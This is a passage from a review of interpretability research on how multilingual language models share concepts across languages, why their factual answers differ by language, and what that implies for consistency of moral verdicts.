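Translation prompts practically require a model to separate a word's meaning from its language. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) instead studies factual recall, where the prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". It covers XGLM and EuroLLM, which have the same basic design as Llama, and mT5, which has separate halves for reading the input and writing the output. The researchers copied the last token's state from an English run into a run in another language. This state carried both the relation to look up ("capital of") and the language in which to answer, and the model applied them to the subject of the new sentence. The paper concludes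 that representations of subjects and relations are largely independent of language, and that only the final step, extracting the answer, is language-specific.

In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation entered the state first and the language second. Dumas and colleagues, who used translation prompts, had found that the language came first and the concept second, and both teams describe the two orders as opposite. The findings conflict less than that suggests, because a translation prompt has no relation to look up apart from "translate into Italian", so the language makes up most of the instruction. In both studies, the particular answer, such as "libro" or "France", came last, after the output language was in place.

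The factual study can show only limited sharing, for two reasons. First, Fierro and colleagues used only facts that the model completed correctly (for EuroLLM, 2,332 in English but 31 in Persian) and left out languages with too few. They therefore examined cases in which the languages already agreed on the right answer, and a wrong answer in Turkish may come about in some other way. Second, the extraction step differed between languages. In XGLM and EuroLLM, attention did most of the extraction in English, while in most of the other languages the small networks that follow attention in each layer did it.

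The most detailed picture of a shared computation comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable stand-in for them. It has 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers could then graph which features activate which others on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the stand-in, they treated it as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it by suppressing or activating features in Claude itself.

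They gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". The graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, and a separate set of features tracked the language of the quotation and picked the right word for "large". The researchers then replaced one ingredient at a time:

- They suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
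- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that detect the language of the prompt. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

The researchers had to raise the synonym features to about four times their normal strength to change the answer. This threshold was much the same in all three languages, which is further evidence of a common mechanism, though the strength required was unnaturally high.

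Of the 27 features classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified graph for all three. The claim that the model uses "the same circuit" therefore holds for the circuit's overall structure, but less well for its individual features.

To see whether the pattern extends beyond opposites, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 60 features are active in the English paragraph, 60 in the Chinese one and 30 in both, the overlap is 30 out of 90, or 33 per cent. They also computed the overlap for unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the first and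 last layers were highly specific to one language, and features in the middle layers were much less so. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was largest for the pairs that do not share a script, English and Chinese and French and Chinese. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that the smaller model does. If sharing grows with size, the much larger models released since should share more, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend.

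English still has a special position in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shared features for "large" connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese equivalents, which rely more on features that select a particular language. The researchers describe a multilingual representation with English as its default output. This would explain many of the English words that appear with the logit lens, which shows the token a state would produce if the model stopped there.

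These examples were also selected because the method worked on them. The researchers estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Models that English does not dominate

Zhong and colleagues had already found that the logit lens shows less English in models trained on less English text. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mainly on English, Baichuan-2 mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a fairly balanced mixture of languages. The hypothesis takes its name from a neuroscience theory that a hub in the brain's temporal lobe combines information from sight, hearing and other sources. The researchers propose that a language model has a similar hub in its middle layers.

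They used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and compared the hidden states at the last token of each. A high similarity means little by itself, so they set a relative condition. With $h_e$ for the English sentence, $h_c$ for its translation and $h_u$ for an unrelated Chinese sentence, they required that

$$\mathrm{sim}(h_e, h_c) > \mathrm{sim}(h_e, h_u)$$

where the similarity is the cosine. All four models met this condition, most clearly in the middle layers. The logit lens gave different results for each kind of model. When Llama-3 read Chinese, its middle layers were closer to English words. When Baichuan-2 read English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese. BLOOM's middle layers had no clear language, and the nearest token was usually a symbol with no obvious meaning.

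BLOOM is the best evidence here against a simple English pivot. Its representations of English sentences and their Chinese translations converged in the middle layers, where they did not resemble English or any other language. Baichuan-2 supports the same conclusion less directly, since it may simply pivot through Chinese.

Wu and colleagues also used English words to steer Llama-3 in other languages. They took the difference between the model's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the hidden states while the model continued 1,000 Spanish texts and 1,000 Chinese product reviews. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as using "Bueno" and "Malo" in Spanish or the equivalent pair in Chinese, usually with little loss of fluency. Schut and colleagues, who found that steering works best with vectors derived from English, cited this work as a partial exception.

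An experiment with sums suggests that a steering vector can do more than make certain words more likely, because the model uses the changed state in its later arithmetic. While Llama was writing sums such as "4=1+3", the researchers used English number words to push the state after the plus sign from "three" towards "two". The model then wrote 2 and added "+1", so that the sum came out right. At best, this happened in 90 per cent or more of 846 sums.

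Similar internal states across languages may not reflect a shared meaning, however. Two translations share a topic and a set of words, and either could make their states similar even if the model had lost track of who did what to whom. A test of this used formal notation instead of a second language. It compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical description of the event and with the same description after swapping the two names. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Baichuan-2 matched the sentence to the correct description better than to the swapped one. BLOOM, the model with the clearest evidence for a hub without English, did little better than chance. This distinction matters for moral questions, since a story about parents who refuse to support a girlfriend is a different story if she is the one who refuses.

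Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, show how BLOOM comes to share representations between languages during training. BLOOM's developers published copies of the model from different points in training, and the researchers examined the smallest version, with 560 million parameters, from step 1,000 to step 400,000. For 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake", they collected English sentences that do and don't mention the concept and machine-translated them into the other languages. They then ranked neurons by how well their activity separated the two groups of sentences, and took the top 500 for each concept in each language.

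By the end of training, any two languages had around 80 of their 500 neurons in common, mostly in layers 10 to 17 of 24. A model of this size has on the order of 100,000 such neurons, so two random sets of 500 would have two or three in common. Early in training, a probe could identify the input language from any layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy had fallen to 57 per cent in the first layer, with another dip in the middle layers.

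The researchers attribute the change to compression. A model with limited capacity can store more if "house", "casa" and "Haus" use the same neurons. On this view, sharing appears even though the training objective doesn't require it. Five sixths of the top neurons were still not shared, and a concept neuron in one language may respond to something slightly different in another.

Their generation experiment shows the change most clearly. They took the top 500 neurons for "earthquake" in Spanish text, fixed them at the activity they typically have when the concept is present, and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000, it wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. When they used neurons identified from Swahili text, the model never wrote in Swahili. So even in a model with a fairly balanced training mixture, a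 shared concept has a default output language, which is one of the languages with the most training text.

### Similarity without shared machinery

The evidence discussed so far comes from models that hold several languages in one set of parameters, but a resemblance between languages in such a model does not by itself show that it processes them together. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) found a resemblance between three separate BERT models, an older design that reads text without writing it. One was trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French, so they had no parameters or training text in common.

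The researchers gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language, about 1,650 sentences, and averaged its hidden states over each sentence. They couldn't compare these states directly because the numbering of the dimensions in a trained model is arbitrary, so dimension 12 in the English model has nothing to do with dimension 12 in the Chinese one. Instead, they used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best lined up one model's states with another's, and tested the match on the other half. The correlation was higher between trained models than between untrained ones, by 0.054 in the first layer, 0.154 in the late middle layers and 0.116 in the last. English and French were generally more alike than either was to Chinese.

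These correlations are modest, but they rise and fall through the layers much like the similarities that Wu and colleagues measured inside single models. The likely reason is that people write about the same world in every language. Models that learn to predict French or Chinese text will both place "mother" near "father" and far from "lake". The researchers found a similar pattern in people, using existing brain scans of English, Chinese and French speakers who had listened to the story. A statistical model fitted to listeners in one language could also predict the brain activity of listeners in the others.

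A model can therefore represent two languages in similar ways without sharing any step of the computation between them. It might have learned a separate representation of the same world for each language. Those representations would probably match only after a rotation, as they do for separately trained models. Zada and colleagues needed no rotation for a BERT model trained on some 100 languages at once, where matching sentences already lay close together, most of all in the middle layers. Dumas and colleagues also used no rotation when they copied a state from a German-to-Italian run into a French-to-Chinese run, and the rest of the model could use it. A state from the English-only BERT would presumably be unusable in the Chinese-only one.

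Patching is much better evidence of a shared representation than any similarity score because it shows that the later layers can use the same state from either language. It does not show whether they would use that state in the same way in a longer, harder task.

### Concepts are not verdicts

Nearly all of this research concerns nouns, facts, opposites and simple sums. Dumas and colleagues drew most of their material from a list of 200 drawable things and acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently. They also left out concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. Riemenschneider and Frank also studied only single concepts, and suggest that culturally embedded ones may need protection from the influence of the languages with the most text.

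The sentiment experiment comes closest of these studies to examining evaluation, since "good" and "bad" express judgments. But the steering vector made product reviews more positive or negative, which doesn't require weighing one person's claims against another's.

These results may not extend to moral verdicts, because the model has to work out a verdict, whereas it only has to recognize a noun like "book" in the prompt. The word "wrong" doesn't appear in the paternity story, so the model has to infer it from the parents' money, the girlfriend's pregnancy, her history of addiction, and whatever it has learned about what families owe each other. Llama-2 could have exactly the same internal state for each of these in English and Chinese and still combine them differently. In both the translation and the factual experiments, the output language was already present at the last token before the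 answer arrived there. Choosing Italian or Chinese doesn't change which fruit "lemon" refers to, but it could change a verdict, so the patching experiments need repeating on moral questions.

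## Why shared representations still give different answers

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Llama-2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The model answered 多伦多 (Toronto), although the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in its middle layers. Researchers use the term cross-lingual factual inconsistency for cases where a model answers a factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Unlike the paternity story, such questions have known correct answers, so researchers can look for the layers where a wrong answer arose.

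### Three stages

Most explanations start from the same three-stage account of how a model answers a question. The early layers (the entry) convert the words of a particular language into a state that depends much less on that language. The middle layers (the shared middle) work on that state, for example by retrieving "Ottawa" from "Canada" and "capital". The last layers (the exit) turn the result into a word of the output language.

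A model asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada can fail at three stages. The entry fails if the model does not connect 加拿大, the Chinese name for Canada, with what it learned about Canada, mostly from English text. The middle fails if the model never learned the capital or retrieves the wrong city, and then it should fail in English too. The exit fails if the model retrieves Ottawa but still writes the Chinese word for Toronto.

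Small failure rates add up. Suppose that the entry succeeds for 95 per cent of Chinese questions, the shared recall step for 90 per cent and the exit for 85 per cent, and that the failures are independent. Accuracy in Chinese is then

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \approx 0.73$$

If entry and exit never fail in English, accuracy in English is 90 per cent. That is 17 points higher than in the other language, although the recall step is identical in both.

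A third language, say Hindi, could have the same three rates and also score 73 per cent, but on a partly different set of questions. If its entry and exit failures are independent of the Chinese ones, the model answers 59 per cent of the questions correctly in both languages and 87 per cent correctly in at least one. Many studies report the ratio of these two numbers, here 68 per cent, as consistency. Two languages with equal accuracy and a shared store of facts would therefore still disagree on many questions.

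### Failures at the exit

To find out which stage fails, Wang and colleagues built KLAR, a dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages. Each question ends with "The answer is:", so the model's next words should be the answer. They tested Llama-2-7B in 12 of the languages and the smallest version of BLOOM in seven. At every layer, they used the logit lens to see how high the correct answer, in the question's language and in English, ranked among all tokens.

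When Llama-2 answered correctly, the English and non-English versions of the answer both began to rise in the ranking around layer 12. From layer 28, the English version fell while the other kept rising. BLOOM went through the same changes at layers 15 and 19.

The researchers compared hidden states for pairs of questions, one in English and one in another language. The second question asked about the same fact, a different fact of the same kind (the capital of Spain instead of Canada), or something unrelated. The states for unrelated questions grew apart around layer 9. In Llama-2, the states for questions about different capitals stayed similar until layer 12, and those for the same fact until layer 28. The model seems to first determine what kind of thing the question asks for, then the answer, and then the language of the answer.

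Wrong answers followed the same course until the last layers, where the wrong word overtook the right one. Wang and colleagues therefore locate the main failure at the exit. As a test, they replaced the last layers with a simple formula,

$$h_N \approx W h_n + b$$

which estimates the final hidden state $h_N$ directly from the state $h_n$ at an earlier layer. They fitted $W$ and $b$ separately for each language, using 25 correctly answered questions for each kind of fact. Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent in Llama-2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 per cent in BLOOM.

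These gains support the diagnosis, but the formula removed only about one error in six in Llama-2 and one in seven in BLOOM, so the gains don't establish that most errors arise at the exit. The formula may be a weak repair, since it is linear and, in Llama-2, takes over at layer 30, two layers after the change of language begins.

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted the two kinds of failure separately and found a different balance. The study asked Llama-3.2-3B for facts of ten kinds, such as currencies and the instruments that musicians play, in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered 21.3 per cent correctly. In 21.7 per cent of the errors, the correct English answer had appeared around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the language of the question. In the other 78.3 per cent, the correct English answer never reached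 the top of the ranking. The first kind of failure therefore affected about 17 per cent of all questions, and the second about 62 per cent.

The two studies count different errors. Wang and colleagues count only errors on facts that the model gets right in English, which leaves out facts it never learned. Some of the 62 per cent may involve such facts, since a model with 3 billion parameters has limited room for details like which instrument a particular musician plays. The questions given to Llama-2-7B were also much easier for it. If a model can retrieve most of the facts it needs, a larger share of its remaining errors will come at the exit.

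The exit failures in Llama-3.2-3B, where the model reached the correct answer in English but did not convert it into the target language, were not due to a lack of vocabulary. When Lu and colleagues gave the model the English answers and asked for a translation, it got 56.1 per cent right. Recall and translation both relied on layers 22 to 27, but the activity inside those layers was only partly alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.5. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for recall questions from the average for translation requests and added the difference at layer 21. This raised the share of correct English intermediates that the model converted correctly from 39.6 to 67.7 per cent. Because one vector served all the languages, it can't have supplied the missing words and must have made the model use a skill it already had.

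### Failures before the exit

When a model makes an error before it translates its answer into the prompt's language, it may lack the fact or may have failed to recall it. Lu and colleagues found signs of failed recall. With English prompts, the word for what the question asks about, such as "religion", was the top token at layer 16 in 43.3 per cent of cases, compared with 32.7 per cent for prompts in the other languages. The researchers averaged the hidden states from prompts that included five worked examples and added the result at layer 3. This vector acted as a general signal to recall a fact and contained no particular fact, yet it made the correct English answer appear more often. Combined with a second vector, it raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by almost 38 in the weakest language. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy even more, so users can get the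 benefit without changing hidden states.

Names are another weak point where input enters the shared representations. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that fails to match a name across two languages also fails to recall facts about it consistently. They ran 12 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on the KLAR facts in all 17 languages. For every fact and pair of languages, the model had to translate the subject (e.g. Canada) and the answer (e.g. Ottawa) in both directions. They counted the names as aligned if at least one of the four translations succeeded.

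Without aligned names, models recalled a fact correctly in both languages less than 10 per cent of the time. Aligned names were far from sufficient, however:

| Model | Facts with aligned names | Facts correct in both languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | more than 99% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 60% |
| OLMo 2 13B (trained mostly on English) | 88% | 24% |
| OLMo 2 1B (trained mostly on English) | 59% | 12% |

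The alignment test requires only one success in four, so these figures understate how poorly names are aligned. The correlation across language pairs was strong (above 0.7 for subjects in every model), but it doesn't show that bad alignment causes the errors, because languages with little training text would have both badly aligned names and badly learned facts.

Liu and colleagues found better evidence by adding the English name in brackets after the original one, so that a Japanese question about France contained both フランス and "France". Consistency rose from 0.39 to 0.55 in OLMo 2 13B and from 0.78 to 0.83 in Gemma 3 12B. The English name supplied a missing link between the Japanese name and what the model had learned in English. The large gain in OLMo suggests that such entry failures are common in models trained mostly on English. Most of the inconsistency in Gemma remained, so it must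 have other causes.

Both kinds of study leave open whether a failure before the exit is enough to change a model's answer, because the model still has to write that answer in another language. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) removed this complication by giving Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions whose answers were the same Latin letters in every language. On a four-option reading comprehension test, the model still scored 80.3 per cent in English, 69.3 per cent in Italian and 55.4 per cent in Hindi and Thai.

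The researchers took the 148 questions that the model got wrong in Italian but right in English. They copied the English hidden state at the next-to-last token into the Italian run, one layer at a time. At layer 14, this corrected 68.9 per cent of the answers. To check whether the English state helped only because it carried the correct answer letter, they also copied in states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. The correction rate with these states was 41.2 percentage points lower. The Italian run had gone wrong by the middle layers, and the content of the English state corrected it more than the answer letter did.

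This result still doesn't show whether the model failed to bring the input into the shared representation or failed in the processing there, because the patched state has been through 14 layers and may contain both the meaning of the passage and the beginnings of an answer. It does show that a model may reach the shared representation for one question and not for another. In 30 of 33 comparisons, hidden states were closer to their English equivalents for the questions that the model got right in both languages, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

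### The case for separate language subspaces

On the three-stage account, a model errs when it fails to get into or out of a common space. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, propose that models often don't use the common space. They suggest that a large model answering in Hindi does much of its processing in a Hindi-specific subspace (a set of directions within the hidden state), where it may also draw on different knowledge.

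Researchers tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Every four layers, they used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the answer options in the question's language and in English translation. In the small models, English dominated the middle layers. In Gemma 2 27B, the options in the question's language were more probable from layer 22 onwards. The researchers also plotted hidden states for 50 questions in many languages. In the middle layers of the 9B model, the languages mostly overlapped. In the 27B model, they overlapped only in part and then separated into clusters.

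In the small models, the languages that stayed furthest from English tended to give answers that agreed least with those in other languages. For Qwen on the reading comprehension test, the correlation between distance from English and agreement was −0.4 in the 3B model, −0.2 in the 7B and zero in the 32B. On a commonsense test with machine-translated questions, it was about −0.9 in all three. Lim and colleagues conclude that leaving the shared space reduces consistency, but less so in larger models because they can store and retrieve knowledge in each language separately.

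This seems to contradict the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku has more features in common between languages than a smaller model does. The two results could both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose, as before, that a hidden state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$. If the language parts of two translations are perpendicular to each other and to the concept part, and equally long, then the cosine between the two states is

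$$\cos = \frac{|z_C|^2}{|z_C|^2 + |z_\ell|^2}$$

With a concept part of length 3 and a language part of length 1, the cosine between the states for two languages is 0.90. If the language part grows to length 4, the cosine falls to 0.36, even though the concept part is the same in both languages. A large model has room to represent the language in more detail while using one set of concepts. Its states would then form separate clusters on a plot, and the logit lens would show Hindi instead of English, but the number of shared features could still rise.

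Patching could show which account is right. If a Hindi run of Gemma 2 27B can use the concept part of an English state at a layer where the clusters are far apart, the separation reflects only the language. If it can't, the model holds different content for the two languages. None of these researchers ran that test on a model of this size.

Lim and colleagues also argue that if models relied on one shared space, their answers in other languages would converge on their English ones as the models improved, yet the largest models are still inconsistent. That argument is weak, because failures in moving into or out of a shared space would also make answers inconsistent. The results also depend on how consistency is measured. Liu and colleagues found that the share of facts correct in both languages rose from 35 per cent in the 1B version of Gemma 3 to 64 per cent in the 12B version. Lim and colleagues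 compared how a model ranks all the answer options, so a model that chooses the right answer in two languages can still score lower for ranking the wrong answers differently.

Their intervention did change answers. They used parallel questions to build a steering vector towards English, much as Kirtane and Huang built their language vectors, and added it while the model answered in another language. Gemma 2 2B's answers became more accurate and more consistent with its English ones, and the opposite vector made them worse. The larger models improved little, perhaps because they had learned to work without English or because they had little room to improve.

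### Repairs as a test of the diagnosis

If a model gives a wrong answer in Arabic because it never learned the fact there, training it on other facts should not help. If it has the fact and can't get to it, practice in answering consistently might. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, put this to the test with 58,807 facts, each as a four-option question in 12 languages. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 (mostly English) and Qwen 2.5 (multilingual), with four methods:

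- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the right answer in each language separately.
- DCO trains the model to spread its probabilities over the options in the same way in every language.
- CM-Align uses the model's English answers as the standard for the other languages.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, gives a point for every language answered correctly and a bonus point when all 12 are right.

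They then tested the models on the KLAR questions, which are not multiple-choice, after removing facts that overlapped with the training data. The table gives changes in percentage points, first for OLMo and then for Qwen.

| Method | Consistency on the trained type of question | Free recall, 7 trained languages | Free recall, 10 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.6 / +3.3 | +1.3 / +2.8 | −0.3 / +4.1 |
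| DCO | +5.9 / +5.9 | +6.3 / −0.6 | +4.0 / +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +1.6 / +1.1 | +11.8 / +5.6 | +8.9 / +3.2 |
| GRPO | −0.1 / +1.6 | +8.4 / +9.4 | +5.9 / +8.2 |

The last column matters most for the diagnosis because it covers facts and languages that were both absent from the training. GRPO raised Qwen's free recall there from 35.8 to 44.0 per cent. The training can't have taught the model those facts in those languages, so it must have improved access to them.

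GRPO may not have improved access from other languages in particular. Von Rad and colleagues argue that it narrows the gap between a model's strong and weak languages, because OLMo's accuracy rose by 162 per cent in Arabic and 55 per cent in Chinese but only 17 per cent in English. These gains are relative to each language's starting accuracy. English gained almost 11 percentage points from a start of 62.9 per cent, while Chinese gained about five, from 9.8 to 15.2 per cent, so the gap between them grew. Part of the improvement must come from the model getting better at answering short factual questions in any language.

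A higher consistency score on multiple-choice questions does not guarantee an improvement on open questions. DCO made Qwen's choices among four options much more alike across languages, but it did not help when the options were removed. The researchers suspect that it mainly moves probability between answers the model could already reach. Extra training on translated talks should help if the problem is poor translation, but it reduced free recall in both models. This fits the finding of Lu and colleagues that the models can translate but don't use that ability, though the unusual format of the training text may also have disrupted how the models answer.

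The evidence from inside the models is limited. After GRPO, OLMo had 38 per cent more neurons specific to English and about a third fewer specific to Bengali and Swahili. The method always selects the most specialized 1 per cent of neurons, so it can show how those neurons are divided among languages but not whether the model as a whole has become less specialized. The researchers didn't intervene on these neurons, and they describe the result as correlational.

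Some inconsistency arises because a question has more than one correct answer. If a person has two nationalities, for example, a model may favour one in English and the other in Bulgarian. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, sampled answers from four models repeatedly and measured how far the distributions of answers diverged between languages, on a scale where 0 means identical. The divergence was 0.13 for capitals and 0.41 for people's occupations.

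He then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. A steering vector moved the answers in the intended direction in eight of nine tests, but it damaged answers to ordinary factual questions. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector worsened answers on 182 subjects and improved them on 36. An instruction to answer from the point of view of someone from the target culture did about as well and caused little damage. The instruction also worked on 50 everyday scenarios per language, written in English, where the model chose between a typically English-speaking response and a typically local one. It raised the share of local choices from 32.7 to 86.0 per cent, while with steering the share was 33.3 per cent.

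Manev concludes that inconsistency is at least partly a problem of selection, meaning that the model has both answers and the language of the question influences which one it gives. The scenario result is weaker support for this than it looks from the numbers. Instructing a model to take a German point of view nearly tells it which option to pick, and a model could follow the instruction even if it never uses that point of view when asked in German. But the occupation questions point to a cause outside the three stages of entry, recall and exit. All three can work, and the answers can still differ because the shared store holds more than one acceptable answer.

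### What carries over to verdicts

A moral verdict is easy to output. "Wrong" is a common word in every language, and Li and colleagues asked only for "Y" or "N" about the paternity story. Exit failures like the one that turned Ottawa into Toronto should therefore be rare. In the worked example, a perfect exit would raise accuracy in Chinese from 73 to 86 per cent. But easy output doesn't make a model consistent, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 25 points lower in Thai than in English on multiple-choice questions, where it only had to write a letter.

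The earlier stages should matter more. The paternity story has no rare names, but the model has to follow several hundred words and the relations between four groups of people, and misreading who owes what to whom can reverse the verdict. Selection is probably more important. The model has learned more than one standard for what parents owe a son's girlfriend, much as it has learned more than one occupation for the same person. A Chinese prompt may favour the standard that protects the family line. Or it might change only how bad the conduct must be before the model calls it wrong.

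These repairs are less suited to moral questions. Steering a model towards English improves its answers when the English answers are more often right, but nobody can check whether that is true of moral verdicts. Lim and colleagues warn that such methods could reinforce cultural bias outside reasoning tasks. Applied to the paternity story, the methods would probably raise agreement by giving Chinese users the English verdict.

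Misreadings are also harder to detect from moral verdicts than from factual answers. A model that misreads a question about a capital will almost always name the wrong city, but one that misreads a moral story still has to choose "wrong" or "acceptable", and may match its English verdict half the time by chance. If it misread a fifth of the Chinese stories and chose at random each time, only a tenth of its verdicts would change, leaving 90 per cent agreement with English.

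## What it means for a model to hold one judgment in several languages

If a model condemns the parents' ultimatum in both English and Chinese, its two verdicts are the same, but the answers can still differ in other ways. A model's answers in two languages can match at four levels:

| Level | The answers match if | What a researcher needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | both are "wrong" or both are "acceptable" | the same question in two languages |
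| Ranking of cases | the model puts cases in the same order of seriousness | ratings or probabilities for many cases |
| Reasons | the model justifies the verdict on the same grounds | written explanations |
| Internal computation | the same parts of the model produce the verdict from similar hidden states | access to the hidden states |

A match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at another. Suppose a model rates the seriousness of three acts from 0 to 10 and calls anything above 5 wrong. In English, it rates reading a partner's messages 6, keeping a lost wallet 7 and missing a grandparent's funeral 8. If its Chinese ratings are 8, 7 and 6, all three verdicts match although the ranking is reversed. If they are 3, 4 and 5, the ranking is the same but all three verdicts change from wrong to not wrong.

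A model can also give the same verdict in two languages for different reasons, as an example from *One Model, Many Morals* shows. Someone explains that they usually exercise with their trainer but have stopped because she is taking a break after overworking herself. The model had to decide whether this explanation was reasonable. In English it answered yes, because the trainer's overwork was a fair and relevant factor. In Russian it also answered yes, but because such a break may indicate that the trainer is inefficient. In Arabic it answered no, because a trainer who can't train effectively isn't worth continuing with. The Russian and Arabic answers reach opposite verdicts even though both cite the trainer's poor performance.

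*MET* (2026), a project on multilingual moral reasoning, has a similar example. For one situation, the grounds chosen were first-principles reasoning in English and contractarianism in Korean. Contractarianism is the view that moral rules bind people who would agree to them. The paper connects the Korean choice to Confucian values, which is odd because the best-known roots of contractarianism are in European philosophy.

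A model's written reasons also may not reflect its internal computation. It could judge an act wrong by different steps in two languages and then write the same stock justification. Or it could compute the same thing in both languages and diverge only in the last few layers, as Llama-2 apparently did when it had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but wrote the Chinese word for Toronto.

### Three systems that always agree

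Imagine three systems that judge stories in six languages. Each gives the same verdict in all six, on every story.

- In the first, clerks turn each story into a diagram of who did what to whom, without words from any language. One judge decides from the diagram.
- In the second, translators turn each story into English. One judge, who reads only English, decides, and the translators put the verdict back into the original language.
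- In the third, there are six judges, one for each language. They have never met, but they attended the same school and learned the same cases from the same teachers.

The verdicts alone do not distinguish these systems. A model holds "one judgment" in the useful sense if the same machinery produces its verdicts in every language. The model runs separately on each prompt, so it never judges all six versions of a story in a single event.

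In this sense, the system with the diagrams and the system with the translators both hold one judgment. If someone persuaded the judge in either system that grandparents owe nothing to an unborn grandchild, the verdicts in all six languages would change together. In the school system, persuading the Hindi judge of this would change only the Hindi verdicts. The six judges in that system hold separate judgments with the same content, so they hold one judgment only in the sense in which six printed copies are one book.

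A model that translates everything into English before judging it still holds one judgment, as does a model that judges from a representation shared across languages. The two differ in what information reaches the judging mechanism. If English has no good equivalent for a Chinese expression about continuing the family line, the model that translates will consistently judge a version of the story that lacks some of its meaning. Evidence that a model works through English therefore helps show what it judges. It is little help in determining whether the model learned one mechanism for all languages or a separate one for each, with the separate mechanisms agreeing because their training was similar.

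The translators may also shape the single judge's verdict. A translator who turns a neutral Chinese phrase into "ultimatum" has already made part of the judgment. Moral language is full of such choices, since "told the police about" and "snitched on" can describe the same act. If all the translators lean the same way, the verdicts will still agree perfectly across languages, even though the translations partly determined them.

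Different parts of a single model could learn to judge in different languages from similar texts, much as students in different schools learn from the same curriculum. Zada and colleagues found that BERT models trained separately on English, Chinese and French represent sentences in similar ways, which is roughly what we would expect if they had learned from similar texts.

Disagreement between languages doesn't prove that a model has a separate moral judgment for each one. People who consider a moral dilemma in a foreign language tend to make more practical choices than they do in their native language. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) reviews research on this "foreign-language effect". The usual explanation is that a foreign language weakens the emotional connection to the situation, so the same person, with the same moral education, can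 reach a different verdict. The effect can shrink as people become more proficient.

### Changing one language's mind

Training a model in one language and testing it in others is a rough way to check whether it holds one judgment across languages. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3-8B in *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, using moral scenarios in English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian, with reference answers. They trained the model further in a single language, on correct answers in one condition and corrupted answers in the other.

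Training the model on correct answers in Indonesian improved its accuracy in all six languages. On paragraph-length scenarios, accuracy rose from 72.1 to 84.5 per cent in English and from 64.6 to 79.4 per cent in Russian. If the model made its judgments separately in each language, training in one would not improve the others like this, unless it taught something general, such as how to answer this kind of question.

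Corrupted training in Indonesian affected the languages much less evenly. Accuracy fell from 57.1 to 28.4 per cent in Indonesian and from 58.2 to 35.9 per cent in Vietnamese, but only from 72.1 to 71.2 per cent in English. If the model used a single shared judgment, it should have given the wrong answers it learned in English too. The result suggests something between one shared judgment and six separate ones, with Indonesian and Vietnamese sharing more with each other than with English.

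These figures warrant some caution because Zhou and colleagues do not state whether the test scenarios were translations of the training ones. If they were, the model may have learned particular answers instead of a general standard. Their results columns for training in English and in Russian are also almost identical on the paragraph-length scenarios, which looks like a copying error.

### Thresholds and flips

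A simple model of verdicts shows what researchers can learn from flips without looking inside a system. Let $s_\ell(x)$ be how severe the model finds case $x$ in language $\ell$, and let $t_\ell$ be the threshold for that language. The verdict is "wrong" if

$$s_\ell(x) > t_\ell$$

In a language model, the severity could be the score for "Y" minus the score for "N" when the question asks whether someone acted wrongly. Suppose this severity is normally distributed across cases, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

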